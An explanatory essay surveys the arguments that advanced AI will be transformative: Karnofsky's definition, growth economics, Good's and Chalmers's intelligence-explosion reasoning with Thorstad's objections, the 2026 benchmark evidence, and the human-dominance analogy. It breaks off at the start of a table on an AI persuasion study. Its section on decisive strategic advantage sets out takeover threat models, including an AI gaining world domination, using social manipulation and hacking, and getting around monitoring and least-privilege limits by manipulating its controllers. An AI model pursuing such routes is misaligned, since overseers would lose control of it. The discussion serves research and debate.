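# Why the AI-safety community expects advanced AI to be transformative: the arguments, their premises and the objections

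## What "transformative AI" means and what the expectation assumes

Transformative AI is AI that changes human society at least as much as farming or industrialisation did. Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause great harm and how to prevent it, expect an effect of that size from any AI that can do most human cognitive work, from bookkeeping to physics. Plenty of economists expect a far smaller effect. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the two ends of the debate. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others find it plausible that world output could grow by more than 30% every year. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and what obstacles it will face.

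### An effect, not an ability

The term took hold through Open Philanthropy, a foundation (now Coefficient Giving) that made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, under which AI counts if it meets at least one of these criteria:

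- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could perform, unaided and for roughly what people cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It drives the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

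The first two criteria describe what a system can do, so the detailed definition covers abilities as well as effects. Karnofsky thought AI that met them would quite likely have the effect the short definition requires, but he noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system might have the abilities and go unused, or run into obstacles that no amount of thinking can remove. Much of the dispute over transformative AI is about whether AI with these abilities would have that effect.

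Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect because AI might matter enormously while lacking many human abilities. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments could speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did and still be no use in most jobs. Two other common terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, are defined by abilities. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, about as well as they do it. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans across nearly all of that work. Karnofsky thought either would probably be transformative, but that AI could also be transformative without reaching either level.

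The opposite case, AGI without a transformation, is also conceivable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that some prominent people already argue that AGI is here, while the transformative economic impacts are still to come. Yet the same paper defines transformative AI by ability, as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the same definition, which is much stricter than Karnofsky's. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) stays closer to his sense, and points out that any threshold that counts automated tasks is flawed because the set of tasks humans do keeps changing. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800, so by that count the economy crossed an "80% of tasks" threshold long ago.

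People who agree that "transformative" describes an effect still use it for effects of very different sizes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) proposes three levels, each involving "practically irreversible change", which no motivated group could undo with its existing knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI would alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, would reach most areas of life and raise productivity across the economy, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also be extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Karnofsky's transformative AI and the AI-safety community's expectation both belong at this radical level. Someone who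 thinks AI will matter as much as electricity can therefore call it transformative in the middle sense and still reject the expectation.

### How large the industrial revolution was

Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition imagined a smaller change than it intended, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was widespread. Muehlhauser tried to correct this impression in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* with a chart of six measures across recorded history: life expectancy at birth, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (a proxy for technology in general) and the share of people living in democracies. All six are nearly flat for about 2,800 years, then change sharply soon after 1800.

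The chart's figures come from a longer personal project, Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* World output per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars a year (at 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, then reached 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years over the whole pre-industrial era, and it has risen by about 36 years since. A universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. The Black Death killed roughly 9.7% of the world's population within a decade and the Second World War killed about 2.9%, but neither seems to have changed the long-run course of any of the six measures.

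The early data are sparse. For life expectancy and poverty before the nineteenth century, Muehlhauser drew smooth lines to represent what historians believe, and his energy and war-making figures cover only the leading regions of West and East. He found no long-run measure of happiness. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the turn, though he thought this "quite plausibly wrong". These problems don't much affect the comparison of sizes, since an estimate for 1800 could be off by a factor of two and the rise afterwards would still be far larger than any before it. The agricultural revolution is missing from the chart because it happened before anyone kept records.

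Output per person rose about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000, which is growth of less than 2% a year. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would multiply the world economy more than 300-fold over another two centuries without a new revolution. The industrial revolution was different because growth sped up and then stayed fast. If AI is being compared to the industrial revolution in economic terms, it has to raise the growth rate again, which is why so much of the debate is about growth rates.

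An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth and 2.6 years at 30%. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives ranges of 20 to 30 years and 2 to 3 years for the two cases, and calls the faster one "explosive growth". He describes it as history at ten times the speed. At that speed, the electrification of British and American factories and homes, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four.

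Authors who turn the comparison with past revolutions into a growth threshold use different numbers. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used growth of 20 to 30% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses the term "transformative effects" only for its extreme scenario, in which US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 (a doubling every five years). Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set the lowest threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, they require total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given bundle of inputs, to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. If productivity normally grew by 1% a year, growth of 3 to 5% would be enough. Some transformations would barely show up in growth figures. For example, a government could change history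 by using AI to make itself impossible to remove, even if the economy kept growing at an ordinary 3% a year.

### Three terms from economics

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a café raises the price of coffee by 10% and sells 5% fewer cups, demand for its coffee has an elasticity of 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign). The important elasticity for AI is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks. At that value, when AI makes one task 1% cheaper relative to the rest, the economy uses only 0.5% more of it relative to the rest. The share of spending on that task therefore shrinks, and the tasks AI cannot do take up a growing part of the economy. If the elasticity is above one, the share spent on the cheaper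 task grows instead, and the tasks AI cannot do take up a shrinking part. Published estimates fall on both sides of one.

*Diminishing returns* occur when each extra unit of an input adds less than the unit before, with the other inputs held fixed. In Davidson's example, giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise world output. Once ten billion were in circulation, another billion would add almost nothing, because there are only so many people to use them.

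A *bottleneck* is a task or input that limits total output however abundant the others become. If a restaurant's only oven is always full, hiring more cooks won't let it bake more bread. In the laptop example, the bottleneck is people. AI that could use a laptop as well as a person would remove that bottleneck, though electricity or raw materials might become the next one.

### The six premises

The expectation is that if AI of a certain ability arrives, the change will be at least as large as the industrial revolution. It doesn't specify when such AI will arrive or whether the change would be good. Karnofsky thought the only defensible position on timing was very high uncertainty, and in 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Davidson says explosive growth would not necessarily be a good outcome, and Muehlhauser counts a worldwide authoritarian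 regime among the possible transformative changes for the worse.

To get from capable AI to a change on that scale, the arguments draw on six premises, though few of them use all six.

1. **AI able to do nearly all cognitive work can be built.** The usual support is that the brain is a physical system, so another physical system could do what it does. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: the brain is a computer "made of meat", and "there is no magic there". This supports possibility in principle. It is silent on whether present methods will get there, and the three economists themselves leave feasibility open.

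2. **Such AI would be cheap to run in great numbers.** Karnofsky wrote this into his criterion about jobs, and it matters because a machine that costs more than the person it replaces changes little. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* calls the computing cost of a suitable substitute for a human worker highly uncertain. A rush of demand could push hardware prices up, although better hardware would probably push them down.

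3. **Cognitive work is what mainly limits technology, output or power.** Agrawal and colleagues describe today's economy as one in which human intelligence is the bottleneck. The model of Korinek and colleagues gives a different picture for research: automating its cognitive part raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold the research back. They regard this as likely a lower bound, since the model stops at 2030 and omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

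4. **AI progress or output feeds back into more AI.** One loop runs through ideas: AI systems find better chips and software, so more AI systems can run and find more ideas. Another runs through money, as machines produce wealth that pays for more machines. Economists call an input accumulable if reinvested output can increase its quantity. Computers qualify and human workers today do not.

5. **Nothing slow, physical, social or legal holds the effect down.** In a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the economist Ben Jones argues that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. Davidson ranks an unforeseen bottleneck of this sort among the strongest objections to his own conclusion.

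6. **People will deploy it.** They may decide not to, or to go slowly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption can be the best course for society when the harms of a technology are uncertain.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines would design better machines. His argument rests mainly on feedback (premise 4). It also needs a narrow version of premise 1, because the AI only has to be good at designing AI. To conclude that very intelligent machines would change the world, the argument also needs premise 3. The argument from human dominance over other animals depends on premise 3 too, applied to power rather than output, but it does not need a feedback loop.

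The argument from workers that can be copied depends most on cheapness (premise 2). Forecasts of explosive growth need all six premises, and they also need machines to take over enough physical work that human labor does not limit growth. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines, whereas automating research alone might not. The recent argument that automated AI research could speed itself up therefore supports a claim about AI progress, but it needs further premises to support one about the wider economy.

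The argument that power would no longer depend on human labour relies on premises 1, 2 and 6, and would hold even if the economy grew no faster than it does today. The first of the two main objections, that unautomated tasks will hold back the rest, applies to premises 3 and 5. The second, that adoption takes decades, applies to premises 5 and 6, and can be correct even if AI becomes as capable as its developers hope.

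## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the oldest argument for a transformation its best-known form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needs only a few lines for it. They come apart into five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
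2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

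The idea predates Good's 1965 article. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a lecture Good gave in 1959. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted that machines would take over all scientific and technological problems and that people would no longer need to work. In 1965 he wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might instead make people redundant.

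Steps 1 to 3 hold almost by definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which Good asserted with the word "unquestionably" rather than argued for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress might not keep accelerating even if machines could do all of AI research, because ideas may get harder to find or the process may run short of an input the machines cannot supply.

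Much of Good's article is about how to reach step 1. He set out a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which he thought a designer would need to understand, but he offered no blueprint. He also defended the effort as worthwhile. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to produce a human brain by having a child. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no basis for the figure. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, which was wrong. He also expected it to run on a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement, a guess that looks much better today.

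### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which premise fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

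1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters). This is the equivalence premise.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters). This is the extension premise.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters). This is the amplification premise.
4. So there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for a much slower process than the word "explosion" suggests. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so someone who denies that machines could be conscious or really understand anything can still accept the conclusion. Chalmers thinks systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the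 world either way.

Chalmers's first argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Emulating the brain means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and an emulation that behaves like a person is human-level AI. Critics have attacked every part of this argument. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that those processes would still be physical, so engineers could build a device that exploits them. The argument would fail if a non-physical mind steered the brain and nobody could reproduce its role. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

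His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. The argument's weakness is that evolution may have needed a very improbable series of events to produce intelligence. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence arises must live on a planet where it did, so its existence on Earth is poor evidence that it is easy to produce.

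Neither argument shows that AI can exceed the human level. Even a perfect emulation of a brain is only as intelligent as that brain. Chalmers therefore bases the extension premise on "extendible methods", which are methods that designers can easily improve. He notes that biological reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce children who are geniuses. Machine learning probably is, because anyone who reaches human-level AI with a learning algorithm can then improve the algorithm or train for longer. An opponent of this argument would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that humans can build intelligence up to exactly their own level and no further.

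A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers sorts defeaters into two groups:

- **Situational defeaters** are disasters, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, and shortages of resources such as energy or money.
- **Motivational defeaters** are disinclination and active prevention. People might decide against building such machines or outlaw them, and AI+ systems might decline to build successors, or block them, if successors would not serve their interests.

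He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. When he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first.

### The hidden premise

Even with no defeaters, the amplification premise requires gains in intelligence to continue from one machine to the next. Chalmers states this assumption explicitly as the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design.

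The table shows how much depends on this. It starts with an intelligence of 1 and multiplies it by each generation's gain. Chalmers gives the halving series as an example of how the thesis could fail.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 2.6 | 107 | grows without limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 1.21 | 1.21 | never exceeds 1.22 |
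| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | 1.55 | grows without limit, but needs about 620 generations to double |

In the halving series, an endless chain of better machines never gets more than about a fifth above where it began. Good's reasoning is true of that chain except for the claim that it leaves humans far behind. But the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough.

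The table shows the number of generations, but how long each one takes matters as much as how large its gain is. At one generation a year, constant gains of 10% need 49 years to reach a hundredfold. For years of progress to happen in months, the design cycle has to shorten. Chalmers gives an extreme case in which each machine is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last, and the first needs two years to build its successor. The second needs one year and the third six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He adds that physics would not allow this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth to infinity in finite time is impossible unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. He argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the cycle could get no shorter.

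Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis in a few sentences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed it at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report. He asked how much a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds, and compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each fission sets off slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows exponentially if each sets off slightly more than one.

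Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of hominid brains. They kept growing over millions of years despite the energy they use, which suggests that the returns to extra brainpower had not fallen sharply. Natural selection did not get better at improving brains as the brains became more intelligent. If roughly constant selection pressure produced steady improvement, a process that gets stronger with each improvement should produce accelerating improvement. He made a similar point about computer chips. Engineers kept doubling the power of chips every couple of years, although their own brains never got faster. If the engineers had been running on those chips, each doubling would have come sooner than the last.

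The evidence is suggestive at best. Hominid evolution only covers intelligence up to the level of modern humans, and it may have favored bigger brains because they helped with language or politics, which have little to do with designing minds. Chipmakers also hired far more researchers over the decades, so the doublings did not come from constant effort. Yudkowsky knew that his examples could be interpreted in other ways, and he asked each side to write down its assumed returns as explicit curves, so that some could be ruled out by checking them against history.

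### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that a sustained acceleration would then raise general intelligence by several orders of magnitude, as Good and Chalmers expect. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth so often peters out. For example, a well-known 1960 model extended the trend in world population and predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

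Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first and the deeper ones take longer. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity behind Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, fell eighteen-fold. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so machine researchers would face it too.

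But chips kept improving exponentially through that eighteen-fold fall because firms kept adding researchers and money. In Good's loop, research effort grows without hiring because each generation of machines supplies more or better researchers. Harder ideas stop the loop only if the difficulty grows faster than the effort. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a threshold, and they find by rough calculation that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

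Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the whole runs only ten times faster. AI research depends on mines, chip factories and power stations, and nobody can speed all of these up a thousandfold overnight. The objection is sound against unlimited acceleration but weaker against a more modest explosion, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The limit depends on the size of the slow part, so if half the work cannot go any faster, the pace can at most double.

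Physical limits raise a related problem. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Nobody in this debate disputes that growth must end somewhere, but Ord points out that a curve can rise through many orders of magnitude before it levels off, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are close to what physics allows. Thorstad concludes only that growth will slow, and the argument from physics does not establish at what level.

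He also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as inputs such as computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This dependence on scale is also a problem for Chalmers, who concedes that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. The argument needs a measure of how good a system is at designing its successor, and neither side has one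 that both would accept.

Finally, Thorstad finds the positive case weak. Chalmers's main example is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer and the average person to design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show whether large returns would continue over many generations. Thorstad adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Thorstad similarly objects that in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes plausible ways to improve an AI, such as training it on a larger library, but gives no reason to expect the improvements to be powerful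 and sustained enough to produce superintelligence.

The criticism shows that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably". The proportionality thesis is an empirical guess about a range of intelligence that no one has observed. Some defenders now make a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper written in reply to recent philosophical critics, defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. That could happen without any machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

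Even if an intelligence explosion happened, it might change society less than Good assumed. Chalmers warns of "correlation obstacles", in which machines might repeatedly improve their own programming ability, for example, without getting better at curing diseases or winning wars. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow gains on AI research tasks from broad gains in economically valuable work. Good's argument that better machines would transform society depends on such abilities improving together, which he took for granted.

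### Whether human-level AI can be built: the evidence by 2026

Thorstad grants the equivalence premise only for the sake of argument. When Chalmers defended it in 2010, he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he had to argue from brains and evolution. There is now also evidence from measurements of AI systems.

METR, a research organisation that tests leading AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude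 Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

These figures also bear on one of Thorstad's challenges. He asked supporters to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that none had. At 89 days per doubling, the time horizon grows about seventeen-fold a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so performance on this measure has grown faster than computing power. But time horizons come mostly from software tasks with a clear test of success, and human researchers did most of the work that produced the rise. The trend therefore shows that AI can improve very quickly, but not whether it could keep up that pace without human researchers.

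Meanwhile, several tests that were very hard for AI models have become much easier for them. In July 2025 the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. These tests use problems with checkable answers,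 so they don't measure much of what people do at work, where goals are vague and mistakes may take months to show.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think AGI may be achievable in a decade or less, but they allow that present methods could reach their limits by 2030. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are more sceptical. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained to predict text does not learn how the physical world behaves, and so cannot plan by predicting the results of its actions. In the Spanish newspaper Expansión that month, Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI. His standing complaint is that neural networks become unreliable when a case differs too much from their training data.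 The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence against a strong version of that complaint, though puzzles are a small and tidy sample of unfamiliar cases.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagrees mainly about when AGI will arrive. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was about a decade away, partly because AI agents do not keep learning as an employee does and do not remember what they were told the day before.

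None of the three holds that human-level AI is impossible. LeCun and Marcus want different methods, and Karpathy expects the current ones to need more years of work. These views are compatible with an equivalence premise that allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive. If LeCun is right, though, forecasts that extend the progress of language models would be weaker. Good's loop would be less affected, because it can start before AGI. A system with a poor grasp of the physical world could still be very good at designing learning algorithms, and one of those algorithms might be the method LeCun is looking for.

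## The argument from human dominance over other animals

The argument from human dominance requires only a large enough gap in intelligence, however it comes about. It doesn't require a chain of machines that each design a better one, as Good's argument does. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people do. If machines became much more intelligent than humans, humanity's future might depend on the machines in the same way.

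Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing humans with other animals. He credits human dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which gave people language, technology and complex societies. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) that nobody watching early humans, who had no claws, armour or venom, would have guessed that their descendants would set off nuclear explosions. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are.

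The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of the other apes because of their brains, not their bodies.
2. The difference between the brains is modest. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same kinds of cells and much the same layout.
3. AI systems could exceed human intelligence by a comparable margin.
4. An advantage of that size would do for machines, against humans, what it did for humans against apes.
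5. So AI systems could gain comparable control over the world, including over humans.

Premise 4 is an analogy from a single case, and that case differs from the one it is meant to predict. AI developers can design, test, restrict and switch off their systems, at least at first, whereas gorillas could do none of this to early humans. The analogy shows that a modest gap in intelligence can lead to a large gap in power, but it doesn't show that this must happen.

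The argument also doesn't predict how fast the economy will grow. People had brains of roughly modern size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so humans took a very long time to become dominant. The argument compares where two species ended up, which doesn't show when or how quickly AI would become dominant. AI systems, or a small group of people who direct them, could gain control without any speed-up in economic growth.

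### Decisive strategic advantage

In his book, Bostrom also asks whether a single AI system, or the project that built it, could end up in charge. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether anyone gets one depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time machines take to go from human level to far beyond it. A six-month lead gives a project little advantage if the transition takes thirty years, because its rivals pass through the same stages soon afterwards. If the transition takes three weeks, as an intelligence explosion might allow, the leader could finish before anyone else begins.

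The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom thinks an AI would have fewer reasons to hold back than a government, which is wary of risking what it already has and needs the cooperation of officials and soldiers who may refuse.

The gorilla analogy gives little support to the stronger claim that a single AI system would dominate. Humans came to dominate other animals while divided into rival groups that never acted as one. By analogy, AI systems might collectively dominate humans while competing with each other. The stronger claim also needs the assumption about speed.

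Bostrom lists six abilities that could turn intelligence into power: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. An AI far ahead in only some of them might use those to acquire the others.

### Whether brains or culture made humans dominant

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate other animals because each generation copies and adds to what earlier ones worked out, and that individual people are not especially clever. When psychologists gave the same tests to apes and to two-and-a-half-year-old children, the children did about as well as chimpanzees on space, quantity and cause and effect, but were far better at learning from other people. Adults also do badly without inherited knowledge. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian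 interior in 1861 after living on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to make safe to eat.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later devised the ARC puzzles, used a similar idea against Good's loop in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people, and that a person who grew up without them would achieve very little. He adds that most people with extremely high IQ scores lead ordinary lives. If Henrich and Chollet are right, civilisation accounts for the achievements that premise 1 attributes to the brain.

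In this account, something about the human brain still makes culture possible, since chimpanzees raised in human homes absorbed almost none of the culture around them. This supports part of premise 1 but casts doubt on premise 4. If the decisive step was becoming able to accumulate culture, humans have already taken it, and more intelligence may not bring a second leap of the same kind. Nobody knows whether another such threshold exists above the human level.

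Language models, however, start with much of what people know because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. When one AI system learns something, its developer can pass the result to every copy at once, while people have to teach each child from the beginning. Henrich's theory also implies that larger and better-connected groups accumulate more knowledge, and AI systems could form very large groups. Genewein and colleagues treat collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, which they measure against large human organisations rather than individual people. On this view, the cultural objection is much weaker against a large group of AI systems than against a single highly intelligent one.

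The knowledge AI inherits from humans has gaps. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that much of what organisations know is not written down. To get beyond existing human knowledge, AI will often need experiments on people or institutions, such as drug trials or tests of economic policies, and societies limit how fast anyone can run those.

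### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that mice, apes, humans and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. They think intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species. Some young chimpanzees, for example, can beat untrained people at remembering where numbers flashed up on a screen. But the argument does not require a single scale. If AI systems were much better than people at every ability on Bostrom's list, their advantage would be clear without combining the abilities into one score. The lack of a scale matters more when AI is ahead on some abilities and behind on others, because it is then unclear which abilities decide the outcome.

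In their other objection, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because of knowledge and technology. The two see AI as another technology that makes humans more powerful. They deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

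That last claim holds only while the people contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most tasks. If much more work became like chess, people with AI would have the use of its intelligence without being more intelligent themselves.

Power also depends on resources and access. A brilliant plan is of little use to a system that has no money, equipment or network connection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable systems from becoming powerful ones. Their proposals include audits, monitoring and "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each system only the permissions its task requires. But Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system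 could get around such barriers by manipulating the people who control them. Early humans also started without resources, but no other species was monitoring them or restricting what they could do.

The dispute therefore depends partly on how much better than people AI can become at influencing others and anticipating events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at many tasks, and that humans are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They admit that this prediction is not fully precise, because they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience in persuasion.

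### The persuasion test

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for cash, with a top prize of £1,000 for every group except the random members of the public.

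| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
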